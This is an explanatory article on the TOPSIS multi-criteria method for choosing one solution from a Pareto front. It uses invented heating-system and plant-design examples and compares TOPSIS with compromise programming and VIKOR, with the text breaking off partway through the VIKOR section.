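# TOPSIS for choosing one solution from a Pareto front under stakeholder weights

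## Why a Pareto front still leaves a choice to make

TOPSIS (technique for order preference by similarity to ideal solution) is a method for choosing one option from a list when the criteria conflict. Ching-Lai Hwang and Kwangsun Yoon proposed it in 1981. Engineers often use it as the last step of multi-objective optimisation, the search for designs that do well on several measures at once, such as a beam that is both cheap and stiff. That search usually produces a set of solutions, known as the Pareto front, rather than a single answer, so somebody has to choose among them. TOPSIS multiplies each criterion by a weight the stakeholders have set, then scores each solution by how close it is to the best values on the front and how far it is from the worst. According to Wang, Nabavi and Rangaiah (2024), in *Selected Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods and Their Applications to Product and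 System Design*, engineers have given rather little attention to choosing from the front.

### Dominance and the front

A criterion is a measured objective, such as cost, on which someone compares solutions. Suppose a housing association has to replace the heating in a block of flats. It cares about yearly cost and yearly carbon dioxide emissions, and wants both low. With made-up figures, its options are these:

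| Heating system | Cost (thousand euros a year) | Emissions (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas boiler | 100 | 80 |
| Hybrid of boiler and heat pump | 150 | 60 |
| Heat pump | 200 | 20 |
| Electric heaters | 220 | 70 |

We can rule out the electric heaters because the hybrid costs less and emits less. One solution dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and strictly better on at least one. If $f_i(x)$ is the value of solution $x$ on criterion $i$, and lower values are better, then $x$ dominates $y$ when $f_i(x) \le f_i(y)$ for every $i$ and $f_j(x) < f_j(y)$ for some $j$. The Pareto front is the set of solutions that no other solution dominates, which here are the boiler, the hybrid and the heat pump.

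Emmerich and Deutz (2018) point out in *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* that dominance compares two solutions without any information about preferences. As a result, it leaves many pairs unranked. Moving from the boiler to the heat pump costs an extra €100,000 a year and saves 60 tonnes, or about €1,667 a tonne. Whether that is a good deal depends on what a tonne is worth to the association, which the table doesn't show. Someone willing to pay €1,000 a tonne would keep the boiler, while someone willing to pay €3,000 would buy the heat pump, and both choices are consistent with dominance.

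Some formulas pick a point from the front without consulting anyone. In *Trade-off ranking method for multi-criteria decision analysis*, Jaini and Utyuzhnikov add up each solution's distances to all the others and prefer the solution with the smallest total. But they also say that the choice requires "additional preferences not included in the original formulation", and their own rule adds such a preference by favoring the middle of the front. Any other formula that selects one solution also adds a preference, whether or not its inventor says so. *A primer on interactive multiobjective optimization*, the introduction to the open-source software package DESDEO, accordingly describes the best solution as subjective and the software as support for the person deciding.

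### Asking before, during or after

If preferences have to come from a person, the analyst must still decide when to ask for them. Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev (2016) classify methods by this timing in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods*.

*A priori* methods ask before the optimisation starts. The decision maker says what matters, the analyst folds the answer into a single formula, and the computer returns the solution that fits it best. The trouble, which *Demonstrating the Applicability of PAINT to Computationally Expensive Real-life Multiobjective Optimization* (2011) describes, is that people may find it hard to state preferences when they have not yet seen a single feasible solution. Interactive methods ask repeatedly along the way: they show a solution, take a reaction and compute another. Miettinen and colleagues favour these largely because the decision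 maker learns what is attainable and can change her mind. They also save computing time, since nobody calculates the stretches of the front that hold no interest. *A posteriori* methods compute the front first and ask afterwards. (There are also no-preference methods, which ask nobody.)

TOPSIS belongs with the *a posteriori* methods, in which the choice comes after the optimisation. Méndez, Frutos and colleagues (2020), in *TOPSIS Decision on Approximate Pareto Fronts by Using Evolutionary Algorithms*, use the phrase "generate first–choose later". In their study, which is typical of this approach, an algorithm finds a spread of welded-beam designs that trade fabrication cost against deflection, and TOPSIS then ranks them. Although TOPSIS applies the weights after the optimisation, a committee can fix them months earlier, in which case it still has to state its preferences without seeing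 the available trade-offs. Choosing afterwards also becomes harder as the number of criteria grows, an objection that *Optimization on Pareto sets* (2023) raises. With two criteria the front is typically a curve that a person can look at, but with six it can be a five-dimensional surface.

In practice, TOPSIS works on a finite sample of that curve or surface, usually generated by an evolutionary algorithm. A popular one is NSGA-II, the second version of the Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm, which keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each round, it picks parents through small random contests, mixes their design variables and perturbs the results to make offspring. It then pools parents and offspring and sorts them into layers. The first layer holds the solutions that nothing in the pool dominates, and each later layer holds those that nothing dominates once the earlier layers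 are removed. The algorithm keeps the best layers, and when only part of a layer fits, it keeps the solutions with the most space around them, which spreads the survivors along the front.

Blank and Deb (2020) introduce the Python package *pymoo* and demonstrate it on a small problem with two criteria. Starting with a population of 40 and producing 10 offspring in each of 40 rounds, the algorithm uses 440 evaluations and ends close to a front they had derived algebraically. On a real problem, no algebraic answer is available for comparison, and the algorithm does not guarantee that its points lie exactly on the true front.

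### The ideal and nadir points

TOPSIS uses two reference points. One is the ideal point, which combines the best value of each criterion on the front. In the heating example it is (100, 20), the boiler's cost and the heat pump's emissions. No such system exists. If one did, it would dominate all the others and there would be no choice left to make.

The nadir point combines the worst values of each criterion on the front, here (200, 80). The electric heaters cost 220, but they do not count because they are not on the front. Deb, Miettinen and Sharma (2009) stress this restriction, which makes the nadir hard to compute with three or more criteria. It is easy with two, because the extreme points (the solutions that are best on one criterion) supply all the numbers, as *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves. Here,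 the boiler and the heat pump give both reference points.

Names for the ideal and nadir points vary between papers. TOPSIS papers often call them the "positive ideal" and "negative ideal", and Jaini and Utyuzhnikov call the nadir the "anti-ideal". "Utopia point" is ambiguous. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (2023) and *Generalized Normal Constraint (GNC)* (2026) use it for the ideal point itself. Elsewhere in optimisation, Miettinen and colleagues reserve "utopian" for a point strictly better than the ideal, and *A Generalized Scalarization Method for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization* (2022) constructs such a point by subtracting a small positive amount from each ideal value, which would turn (100, 20) into something like (99.9, 19.9). The shift serves only a numerical purpose.

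### Units and weights

Distances to these points depend on the units. In the table's units, the straight-line distance from the ideal point is 60 for the boiler, $\sqrt{50^2 + 40^2} \approx 64$ for the hybrid and 100 for the heat pump, so the boiler is nearest. Recording the same emissions in kilograms changes the boiler's distance to 60,000 and the hybrid's to about 40,000, while the heat pump's stays at 100, so the heat pump becomes nearest.

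Normalisation removes this dependence by putting the criteria on a common scale. Wang and colleagues list four ways of doing it, two of which matter most here. Vector normalisation divides each value by the square root of the sum of squares of its criterion's values. Range normalisation rescales each criterion so that its worst value is 0 and its best is 1. Applied to the front, range normalisation turns the boiler into (1, 0), the hybrid into (0.5, 0.33) and the heat pump into (0, 1), with the ideal point at (1, 1). The distances are now 1, 0.83 and 1, so the hybrid is nearest. Each of the three scales has produced a different winner. The last result doesn't depend on the units, but range normalisation gives the full range of cost, €100,000, the same importance as the full range of emissions, 60 tonnes, and nobody at the housing association made that judgement.

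Weights are where stakeholders are supposed to put their own judgement in. A stated weight is the number a stakeholder assigns to a criterion, with all the weights summing to 1, and it is meant to express how much that criterion matters relative to the others. (Analysts sometimes compute weights from the data instead. The entropy method, for instance, gives more weight to criteria on which the solutions differ more, which tells one about the solutions and nothing about anybody's wishes.)

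"How much it matters" can mean the extra cost a person would accept for one tonne less, which Miettinen and colleagues call the marginal rate of substitution. It can also mean importance in a looser sense that a person can report before seeing any figures. The two can easily disagree. In a simple weighted total of the range-normalised values, equal weights imply a price of €1,667 a tonne, and few people who answer "equally important" have that price in mind. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) cautions that weights in distance-based formulas scale deviations from the ideal point and do not state preferences directly.

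### The weighted sum and the dent

The most obvious way to use weights is to multiply each criterion by its weight, add the results, and choose the solution with the best total. If all the weights are positive, this weighted sum always selects a solution on the front, because a dominated solution has a worse total than any solution that dominates it. But Emmerich and Deutz show that a front that is not convex can contain points that no set of weights will select.

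The hybrid is one of them. On a plot with cost increasing to the right and emissions increasing upwards, the boiler is high on the left and the heat pump is low on the right. A straight line between them passes through 50 tonnes at the hybrid's cost of 150, but the hybrid sits above it, at 60. The front has a dent there, where it lies further than the line from the ideal corner at the bottom left. The weights set the tilt of a ruler. If the ruler slides up from the bottom left at that tilt, the first point it touches has the best total. Whatever the tilt, the ruler reaches the boiler or the heat pump before it reaches the hybrid.

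A weighted sum puts a fixed price on a tonne of carbon dioxide. The hybrid beats the boiler only if that price is above €2,500, since it saves 20 tonnes for €50,000. It beats the heat pump only if the price is below €1,250, since the heat pump saves another 40 tonnes for another €50,000. No price meets both conditions, so a weighted sum never selects the hybrid. Changing the normalisation does not help, because it only changes which weights correspond to a given price.

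How much this matters depends on the preferences of the person choosing. For someone who would trade money against carbon at a constant rate, the hybrid is the wrong choice and the weighted sum correctly excludes it. The objection matters when that rate varies, for example when the association would rather be middling on both criteria than terrible on either. *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method* (2016) calls it a strong assumption that one objective can always compensate linearly for another, which seems fair.

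Measuring distance from the ideal point can allow more of the front to be selected. For example, the weighted Chebyshev distance picks the solution whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest. With equal weights on the range-normalised values, the hybrid wins because its largest shortfall before weighting is 0.67, against 1 for each of the others. Emmerich and Deutz show that, with a suitable reference point, every point on the front wins under this rule for some choice of weights, so the decision depends entirely on the weights.

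### Where the views part

Four questions separate the people who recommend one selection rule over another, and the heating example is enough to raise them all.

Choosing one solution from the front requires checking whether a stakeholder's weight still has the intended influence after normalisation has stretched or squeezed its criterion. It also requires deciding whether distance from the worst point, the nadir, should count. On the range-normalised scale, the hybrid is nearest to the ideal point, but the boiler and the heat pump are both farther from the nadir, at a distance of 1 compared with the hybrid's 0.60. TOPSIS takes both distances into account. Its closest rival, compromise programming, chooses the feasible point with the smallest weighted distance to the ideal and ignores the nadir.

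Another question is whether other solutions should affect the choice. Suppose the gas boiler goes off the market. The hybrid is now the cheapest system on the front, and range normalisation rescales the objectives. The hybrid used to be closer to the ideal point than the heat pump, at a distance of 0.83 rather than 1, but now both are exactly 1 away, even though neither system has changed.

Someone must still decide whose weights to use. The tenants may pay the bill while the city council has a climate target to meet, and averaging their weights may lead to a compromise that neither would accept.

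## The case for TOPSIS, and how it works

### Origin, and why there are two reference points

Hwang and Yoon included their own method, TOPSIS, in their 1981 textbook *Multiple Attribute Decision Making Methods and Applications*, a survey of the field for students and researchers. William Fox, in a 2017 textbook excerpted by Taylor & Francis, traces the method to a dissertation at Kansas State University. "Multiple attribute" problems involve choosing from a finite list, such as the machine tools in a catalogue, while "multiple objective" problems, the subject of an earlier volume, involve searching a continuous range of designs. Hwang and Yoon built TOPSIS for finite lists, so it suits Pareto fronts from evolutionary algorithms, which return a list of solutions.

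*Compromise solution by MCDM methods* (Opricovic and Tzeng, 2004) summarises the basic principle of TOPSIS as choosing the option that is as near as possible to the ideal point and as far as possible from the nadir. (MCDM stands for multi-criteria decision making.) TOPSIS uses both distances because the option nearest to the ideal point may not be the farthest from the nadir. The hybrid heating system, for example, is the nearest to both. Its closeness to the nadir counts against it, so it scores 0.42, compared with 0.50 each for the boiler and the heat pump.

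Yoon published a further paper in 1987, on reconciling different compromise solutions. In *TOPSIS for MODM*, Lai, Liu and Hwang (1994) then extended the method to continuous problems, which have infinitely many solutions and so can't be scored one by one. They replaced all the original objectives with two, minimizing the distance to the ideal and maximizing the distance from the nadir. They graded how satisfactory each distance was, using membership functions from fuzzy set theory, and searched for the design whose lower grade was as high as possible. Opricovic and Tzeng report that the two grades are equal at this solution. The procedure doesn't use the ratio of distances that gives ordinary TOPSIS its score. Lai, Liu and Hwang illustrated it on water quality management in the Bow River Valley.

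### The procedure

The analyst starts with a decision matrix, a table with one row for each solution and one column for each criterion. Each criterion also needs a weight and a direction, meaning whether high or low values are better. As before, $f_i(x)$ is the value of solution $x$ on criterion $i$.

The first step is to normalise. Hwang and Yoon used vector normalisation:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x)}{\sqrt{\sum_y f_i(y)^2}}$$

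The sum runs over every solution $y$ in the table. Range normalisation is the main alternative:

$$r_i(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_i^{\text{worst}}}{f_i^{\text{best}} - f_i^{\text{worst}}}$$

This formula works whether high or low values are better. If low values are better, the numerator and denominator are both negative (or the numerator is zero), and the best value still scores 1. The formula fails only when every solution has the same value on a criterion, because it then divides by zero. The analyst can drop such a criterion, since it doesn't distinguish between the solutions.

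The second step multiplies each normalised value by the stated weight of its criterion:

$$v_i(x) = w_i \, r_i(x), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

The third step finds the ideal point and the nadir point by taking the best weighted value, $v_i^+$, and the worst, $v_i^-$, in each column. With range normalisation, these are always $w_i$ and 0. With vector normalisation, the analyst has to look them up, remembering that the best value in a cost column is still the smallest.

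The fourth step measures the straight-line, or Euclidean, distance from each solution to both points:

$$D^+(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(v_i(x) - v_i^+\right)^2}, \qquad D^-(x) = \sqrt{\sum_i \left(v_i(x) - v_i^-\right)^2}$$

The fifth step combines them into the closeness score:

$$S(x) = \frac{D^-(x)}{D^+(x) + D^-(x)}$$

A solution at the ideal point would score 1, one at the nadir would score 0, and one equally far from both scores 0.5. The last step sorts the solutions from highest to lowest score.

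*TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) restates the 1981 algorithm clearly, but its score formula puts the distance to the ideal in the numerator. This is presumably a misprint, and programming it as printed would reverse the ranking, so it is worth checking which distance is in the numerator when copying the formula from a paper.

TOPSIS can rank solutions differently from a weighted sum because it uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance, which squares the differences along each criterion. If the analyst simply added up those differences, giving the Manhattan distance, a solution closer to the nadir would be farther from the ideal by the same amount, so $D^+ + D^-$ would be the same for every solution. The score would then rank the solutions exactly as a weighted sum of the same normalised values does. Ciardiello and Genovese (2023), in *A comparison between TOPSIS and SAW methods*,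 note that with Euclidean distance the score has no additive property (SAW, for simple additive weighting, is their name for the weighted sum).

### Which normalisation

Opricovic and Tzeng use an example to show why the first step, normalisation, deserves thought. A beginner is choosing one of three mountains to climb and wants low risk and high altitude, with equal weights. The safest mountain is also the lowest, and the riskiest is the highest. With risk on a scale from 1 to 5 and altitude in metres above sea level, TOPSIS with vector normalisation ranks the safest mountain first, with a score of 0.762 against 0.722 for the middle one. They then renumber the risk scale to run from 6 to 10 and record altitude in kilometres above the foothills. The mountains are the same, but the middle one now ranks first with 0.612 and the safest ranks last.

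This happens because vector normalisation cancels a change of unit that only multiplies, such as metres to kilometres, but not one that also moves the zero, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit. Range normalisation cancels both, and gives the middle mountain 0.617 either way. A subjective risk scale has no natural zero, so I see little reason to use vector normalisation for such criteria. The objection is weaker for cost or tonnes of carbon dioxide, where zero means none.

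Lai and Hwang brought range-based scaling into TOPSIS in 1994. Their formula divides by the range without first subtracting the worst value. The subtraction would shift all the solutions by the same amount, so omitting it doesn't change any of the distances.

### Five plant designs

Suppose an optimiser has produced a front of five designs for an industrial plant. The figures are invented, and lower is better on both criteria. The last two columns show the range-normalised values.

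| Design | Cost (million euros) | Emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Cost, normalised | Emissions, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 101 | 36 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| C | 103 | 22 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| D | 106 | 14 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| E | 110 | 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Costs run from 100 to 110, so design C, at 103, gets $(110 - 103)/10 = 0.7$. Emissions run from 10 to 50, so C, at 22, also gets $(50 - 22)/40 = 0.7$.

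With equal weights of 0.5, the ideal point is (0.5, 0.5), the nadir is (0, 0), and C sits at (0.35, 0.35). Its distances and score are:

$$D^+ = \sqrt{0.15^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.212, \qquad D^- = \sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.35^2} \approx 0.495$$

$$S = \frac{0.495}{0.212 + 0.495} \approx 0.700$$

Design D sits at (0.20, 0.45), which gives:

$$D^+ = \sqrt{0.30^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.304, \qquad D^- = \sqrt{0.20^2 + 0.45^2} \approx 0.492$$

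$$S = \frac{0.492}{0.304 + 0.492} \approx 0.618$$

The next table shows the results for all five, along with the scores for a company that weights cost at 0.8 and emissions at 0.2.

| Design | Distance to ideal, equal weights | Distance to nadir, equal weights | Score, equal weights | Score, 0.8 on cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.800 |
| B | 0.329 | 0.483 | 0.595 | 0.826 |
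| C | 0.212 | 0.495 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| D | 0.304 | 0.492 | 0.618 | 0.433 |
| E | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.200 |

With equal weights, C scores highest by a comfortable margin, though E would rank first under vector normalisation. With a weight of 0.8 on cost, the ideal point moves to (0.8, 0.2) and B moves to (0.72, 0.07). B is $\sqrt{0.08^2 + 0.13^2} \approx 0.1526$ from the ideal and $\sqrt{0.72^2 + 0.07^2} \approx 0.7234$ from the nadir. Its score is about 0.826, just above A's.

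Under equal weights, C is the nearest design to the ideal but not the farthest from the nadir, since A and E are both slightly farther, at 0.500 against 0.495. In the TOPSIS score, a gain in one distance can offset a loss in the other, so the winner need not satisfy both halves of Hwang and Yoon's principle, even in an easy case. Opricovic and Tzeng quote a textbook from 2000 that says the option nearest to the ideal is guaranteed to be the farthest from the negative ideal, and point out that this is not always true.

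Susmaga, Szczęch and Brzezinski (2023), in *Towards Explainable TOPSIS*, offer a helpful way to see what the score rewards. With range normalisation and equal weights, both distances depend on only two things: the mean $M$ of a solution's normalised values and their standard deviation $\sigma$, which measures how uneven they are. Apart from a constant factor that cancels in the score,

$$D^- = \sqrt{M^2 + \sigma^2}, \qquad D^+ = \sqrt{(1 - M)^2 + \sigma^2}$$

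C has a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0. D has a lower mean, 0.65, and a higher standard deviation, 0.25, and both differences lower its score. Under the formulas, a higher standard deviation lowers the score of any solution whose mean is above one half and raises the score of any solution whose mean is below it. Susmaga and colleagues extend the result to unequal weights by rescaling the mean and the standard deviation, so they can plot a ranking in two dimensions regardless of the number of criteria.

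### What the method assumes

*A state-of the-art survey of TOPSIS applications* (Behzadian, Khanmohammadi Otaghsara and colleagues, 2012) lists three requirements for the criteria: they must be numerical, be monotonic, and have commensurable units. Normalisation is supposed to make the units commensurable, but the other two requirements need more attention.

A rating such as "appearance, from 1 to 5" is numerical, but TOPSIS treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, whether or not the rater meant that. A criterion is monotonic if more of it is always better or always worse. Room temperature is not monotonic, since 10 degrees and 35 degrees are both bad, so the analyst has to replace it with something like the deviation from 21 degrees. Susmaga and colleagues add that each criterion needs finite bounds, because TOPSIS measures distance from the best and worst values.

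TOPSIS also assumes that criteria compensate for one another. Ciardiello and Genovese define compensation as the possibility of offsetting a disadvantage on one criterion with a large enough advantage on another. With enough weight on cost, design A comes first despite having the worst emissions of the five. Weights can't express a legal cap on emissions, so if the law sets one at 40,000 tonnes, the company has to remove A before scoring.

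The literature is muddled on whether the criteria must be independent. Ciardiello and Genovese write that TOPSIS requires independent criteria, citing the survey by Behzadian and colleagues, who actually say that TOPSIS does not require preferences over the attributes to be independent. Independence of the criteria is a different condition from independence of preferences over them.

One kind concerns the data. If two criteria measure nearly the same thing, TOPSIS counts it twice. Suppose the company adds two more columns to the five-design table, fuel burned and carbon tax owed, and both rise and fall exactly in step with emissions. If all four criteria get equal weight, D scores 0.720 and overtakes C, which stays at 0.700. The company's choice changes even though it has learned nothing new about the plants. "Requires" is too strong, because the calculation still runs with overlapping criteria,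 but the weights no longer show how much each concern actually counts.

The other kind concerns preferences. An additive total such as the weighted sum makes sense only if the rate at which someone would trade cost for emissions does not depend on a third criterion, such as noise. With TOPSIS, that rate can depend on the third criterion, because every criterion enters both distances and the score is a ratio of them. In that sense Behzadian and colleagues are right. But this interaction comes from the geometry of the method, not from anyone's choice. TOPSIS has one weight for each criterion and none for combinations, so a stakeholder who would accept a noisy plant only if it were also very clean cannot express that condition. In practice, anyone who uses TOPSIS is assuming that such interactions do not matter.

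### A dominated solution never scores higher

No selection rule should score $y$ above $x$ if $x$ dominates $y$. TOPSIS meets this basic requirement, and the proof is short.

Suppose $x$ dominates $y$ and both are in the table. Normalising and multiplying by a non-negative weight never reverse the order of two values, so on every criterion $v_i(x)$ is at least as good as $v_i(y)$. The ideal value $v_i^+$ is the best in the column and the nadir value $v_i^-$ is the worst, so both solutions lie between them. That means $x$ is at least as close to the ideal as $y$ on each criterion, and at least as far from the nadir:

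$$|v_i(x) - v_i^+| \le |v_i(y) - v_i^+|, \qquad |v_i(x) - v_i^-| \ge |v_i(y) - v_i^-|$$

Squaring these, adding them up and taking roots gives $D^+(x) \le D^+(y)$ and $D^-(x) \ge D^-(y)$. If $D^-(y) = 0$, then $y$ scores 0 and cannot beat anything. Otherwise, dividing the top and bottom of the score by $D^-$ gives

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{1 + D^+(x)/D^-(x)} \ge \frac{1}{1 + D^+(y)/D^-(y)} = S(y)$$

Opricovic and Tzeng call the last step the "regular" situation, in which one alternative is both closer to the ideal and farther from the negative ideal. If $x$ is strictly better on a criterion with a positive weight, both distances differ and $x$ scores strictly higher. If all weights are positive, the winner is therefore always on the front, even if the table includes some dominated solutions.

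A dominated solution can still score higher than solutions that do not dominate it. A sixth design, F, with a cost of 104 and emissions of 23, is worse than C on both criteria. With equal weights, F scores 0.637, below C but above A, B, D and E, which are all on the front. Someone who wants a runner-up as well as a winner should remove dominated solutions first.

The proof also depends on both solutions lying between the two reference points. This can fail when an analyst takes the nadir from the front but scores solutions that are off the front. For example, a design G that costs 110 and emits 50 would be exactly at the nadir of the five designs, and it would dominate a design H that costs 130 and also emits 50. But with equal weights, G would score 0 because it is at zero distance from the nadir, while H would score 0.387 because it is far from the nadir, though on the worse side. An analyst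 can avoid this by scoring only solutions on the front or by taking the best and worst values from everything in the table.

### The advocates' case

Behzadian and colleagues found 266 papers on TOPSIS in 103 journals between 2000 and their survey in 2012, about half of them on supply chains or on design, engineering and manufacturing. This popularity shows that analysts find the method convenient, but not that it led them to good suppliers or factory sites. Wang and colleagues give more specific reasons to use it: its principle is simple, it needs little input from users, and it can handle criteria of very different sizes.

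The biggest attraction of TOPSIS is probably that it needs few inputs. With six criteria, stakeholders supply six weights and the direction of each criterion. VIKOR, the rival method that Opricovic developed, also requires a parameter that sets the balance between overall performance and the single worst shortfall. Opricovic and Tzeng regard the lack of such a parameter in TOPSIS as a fault, because the formula fixes the relative importance of the two distances without anyone's input. An advocate can reply that most committees would not know how to set the parameter, and that it gives an analyst one more way to steer the result.

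TOPSIS needs weights as an input, and one popular way to get them is the analytic hierarchy process, in which decision makers compare the criteria two at a time. Wang and colleagues give the number of comparisons as $n(n-1)/2$ for $n$ criteria, which is 15 for six criteria. If a committee gets its weights this way, the whole procedure takes more work than TOPSIS alone.

Another advantage is that TOPSIS gives every solution a single score, so any two can be compared, and the ranking cannot put A above B, B above C and C above A. Ties are possible, as A and E show. A complete ranking is useful when the first choice falls through, for example because the plant fails to get planning permission. Wang and colleagues advise looking closely at the three or four highest-ranked solutions before choosing one, since the criteria may leave out some considerations.

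TOPSIS takes very little computation by the standards of optimisation. A front of 1,000 solutions with six criteria contains 6,000 numbers, and TOPSIS needs only a few passes through them. Wang and colleagues run it in an Excel workbook. A committee can therefore change a weight in a meeting and see the new ranking at once. Ciardiello and Genovese point out that a weighted sum takes even less computation, so TOPSIS has this advantage only over more elaborate methods.

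That leads to what seems to me the best argument for the method, which is that anyone can inspect the weights and test them.

 For the five designs, it is possible to work out exactly which weights lead to which choice:

| Weight on cost | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 0.13 | E |
| 0.13 to 0.39 | D |
| 0.39 to 0.63 | C |
| 0.63 to 0.86 | B |
| Above 0.86 | A |

If half the committee wants a weight of 0.45 on cost and the other half wants 0.60, they don't need to agree, because C wins either way. If they are split between 0.55 and 0.70, the table shows that the weight they choose decides between B and C. *Managing Critical Rank Reversals in TOPSIS* (Shih, Shyur and Hu, 2026) does something similar for four alternatives with four criteria. Each alternative is best on one criterion, so each can come first under some set of weights, and the paper uses a nonlinear program to find how far a weight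 can move while a given alternative stays first.

Ciardiello and Genovese also prove that, outside special cases, a small change in any one weight changes the score. When distance means only the largest single shortfall, by contrast, a weight can have no effect. Design C is one of the special cases. It achieves 70% of the available range on both criteria, so it scores 0.700 whatever the weights are, and the other designs rise above or fall below it as the weights change.

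Finally, TOPSIS uses the same formulas for two criteria or twenty. Wang and colleagues include a dataset that compares 21 machine tools on seven criteria, among them price, spindle speed and tool capacity. TOPSIS ranks the solutions by score, which gives people a list they can read even when the front is too complex to take in by eye.

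## The case for measuring distance to the ideal alone

TOPSIS combines two distances, but it grew from an idea that used only the distance to the ideal. In *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems* (1973), P. L. Yu considered a group whose members each have their own measure of how good a decision is. Usually no feasible decision reaches the ideal point, where every member gets their best outcome. Yu proposed the decision that minimises "group regret", the distance from that point. Milan Zeleny developed the idea for problems with several criteria under the name compromise programming, the title of a chapter he published in 1973.

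### Which distance

Yu's regret is a family of distances, one for each value of a number $p$. Let $d_i(x) = 1 - r_i(x)$ be the shortfall of solution $x$ on criterion $i$, the share of the available range that it gives up, where $r_i(x)$ is the range-normalised value. The weighted $L_p$ distance to the ideal is

$$L_p(x) = \left(\sum_i \left[w_i \, d_i(x)\right]^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1$$

With $p = 1$, the distance is the sum of the weighted shortfalls, or total loss. A gain on one criterion can make up for a loss of the same weighted size on another, however badly the solution already does on the second. With $p = 2$, it is the straight-line distance that TOPSIS also uses. Squaring increases the share of the total that comes from large shortfalls. Design B from the five plant designs has shortfalls of 0.10 on cost and 0.65 on emissions, so emissions make up 87% of the plain sum but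 98% of the sum of squares. As $p$ grows, the distance depends more and more on the largest weighted shortfall, and at $p = \infty$ it equals that shortfall. *Geometric compromise programming* describes $p = 1$ as allowing maximum compensation between criteria and $p = \infty$ as allowing none.

Here are the five designs with equal weights:

| Design | Cost shortfall | Emissions shortfall | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | $p = \infty$ |
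|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.375 | 0.329 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.304 | 0.300 |
| E | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

C is nearest for every value of $p$, but in other cases the nearest solution can change with $p$. With a weight of 0.8 on cost, A has the smallest total loss (0.20 against 0.21 for B), while B has the smaller worst shortfall (0.13 against 0.20). In the heating example, the hybrid is farther from the ideal than both of its rivals at $p = 1$ but nearer than both once $p$ exceeds about 1.3.

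Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, work through a case where every value of $p$ gives a different answer. A cart starts at rest one metre to the right of a mark and can accelerate at up to one metre per second squared in either direction. It has to finish at the mark, and the two criteria are a short travel time and a high rightward velocity on arrival. These conflict, because to arrive moving right the cart must first overshoot the mark and come back. The fastest trip takes 1.41 seconds, and the highest possible velocity, given a limit on how far the cart may overshoot, is 2.45 metres per second. Their formulas give these compromises:

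| $p$ | Time (s) | Velocity (m/s) | Total regret | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 3.04 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 2.68 | 0.54 | 3.18 | 1.91 |
| ∞ | 3.08 | 0.79 | 3.32 | 1.66 |

As $p$ rises, the total regret grows and the largest single regret shrinks. Yu and Leitmann report that, under mild conditions, this holds for any problem with two criteria and a convex front (one without dents). So $p$ sets a balance between the group as a whole and its worst-off member, and somebody has to choose it. The control theorist Salukvadze had proposed $p = 2$, but Yu and Leitmann see "no special reason" to pick that point over its neighbours. They also concede that the answer depends on the scales. The example adds seconds to metres per second, so measuring time in minutes would change all the compromises, barring coincidence.

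In 1987 Yoon, one of the inventors of TOPSIS, complained that compromise solutions can give conflicting rankings depending on the distance function and on whether the analyst measures from the ideal or the nadir. TOPSIS removes both choices by using Euclidean distance ($p = 2$) and measuring from both points. Supporters of the ideal alone think that using both points is a mistake, and some of them also prefer to leave the choice of $p$ open.

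### VIKOR

VIKOR is Serafim Opricovic's attempt to use both ends of Yu's scale at once. (The name abbreviates the Serbian for multi-criteria optimisation and compromise solution.) The analyst first computes two numbers for each solution, which are the $L_1$ and $L_\infty$ distances under new names:

$$S(x) = \sum_i w_i \, d_i(x), \qquad R(x) = \max_i \, w_i \, d_i(x)$$

Lower values of $S$ and $R$ are better. Opricovic and Tzeng say that the smallest $S$ gives the "majority" its maximum group utility and the smallest $R$ gives the "opponent" the least individual regret. These labels come from Yu's setting, where each term belonged to a person, but the terms in an ordinary VIKOR table belong to criteria, so the labels don't refer to actual voters.

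The next step rescales $S$ and $R$ so that the best value on the list becomes 0 and the worst becomes 1, and then mixes them:

$$Q(x) = v \, \frac{S(x) - S^{\text{best}}}{S^{\text{worst}} - S^{\text{best}}} + (1 - v) \, \frac{R(x) - R^{\text{best}}}{R^{\text{worst}} - R^{\text{best}}}$$

The parameter $v$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on total loss, and the worst shortfall on any one criterion gets weight $1 - v$. Opricovic and Tzeng use 0.5, which they associate with consensus. Higher values correspond to majority rule, while lower values let a large shortfall on one criterion act somewhat like a veto.

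The solution with the lowest $Q$ becomes the single recommendation only if it passes two tests:

1. Acceptable advantage: its $Q$ must be lower than the runner-up's by at least $1/(J-1)$, where $J$ is the number of solutions.
2. Acceptable stability: it must also rank first on $S$, on $R$ or on both.

If the first test fails, VIKOR returns the leader and every solution whose $Q$ is within $1/(J-1)$ of the leader's. If only the second fails, it returns the top two. The first test stops the analyst from declaring a winner when its lead is trivial. The second is needed because a solution can have the best $Q$ without being nearest to the ideal by either measure. Opricovic and Tzeng suggest that the returned set could be a basis for negotiation.

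For the five designs with equal weights and $v = 0.5$, C has the best $S$ and the best $R$, so its $Q$ is 0. D follows with

$$Q = 0.5 \times \frac{0.35 - 0.30}{0.50 - 0.30} + 0.5 \times \frac{0.30 - 0.15}{0.50 - 0.15} \approx 0.339$$

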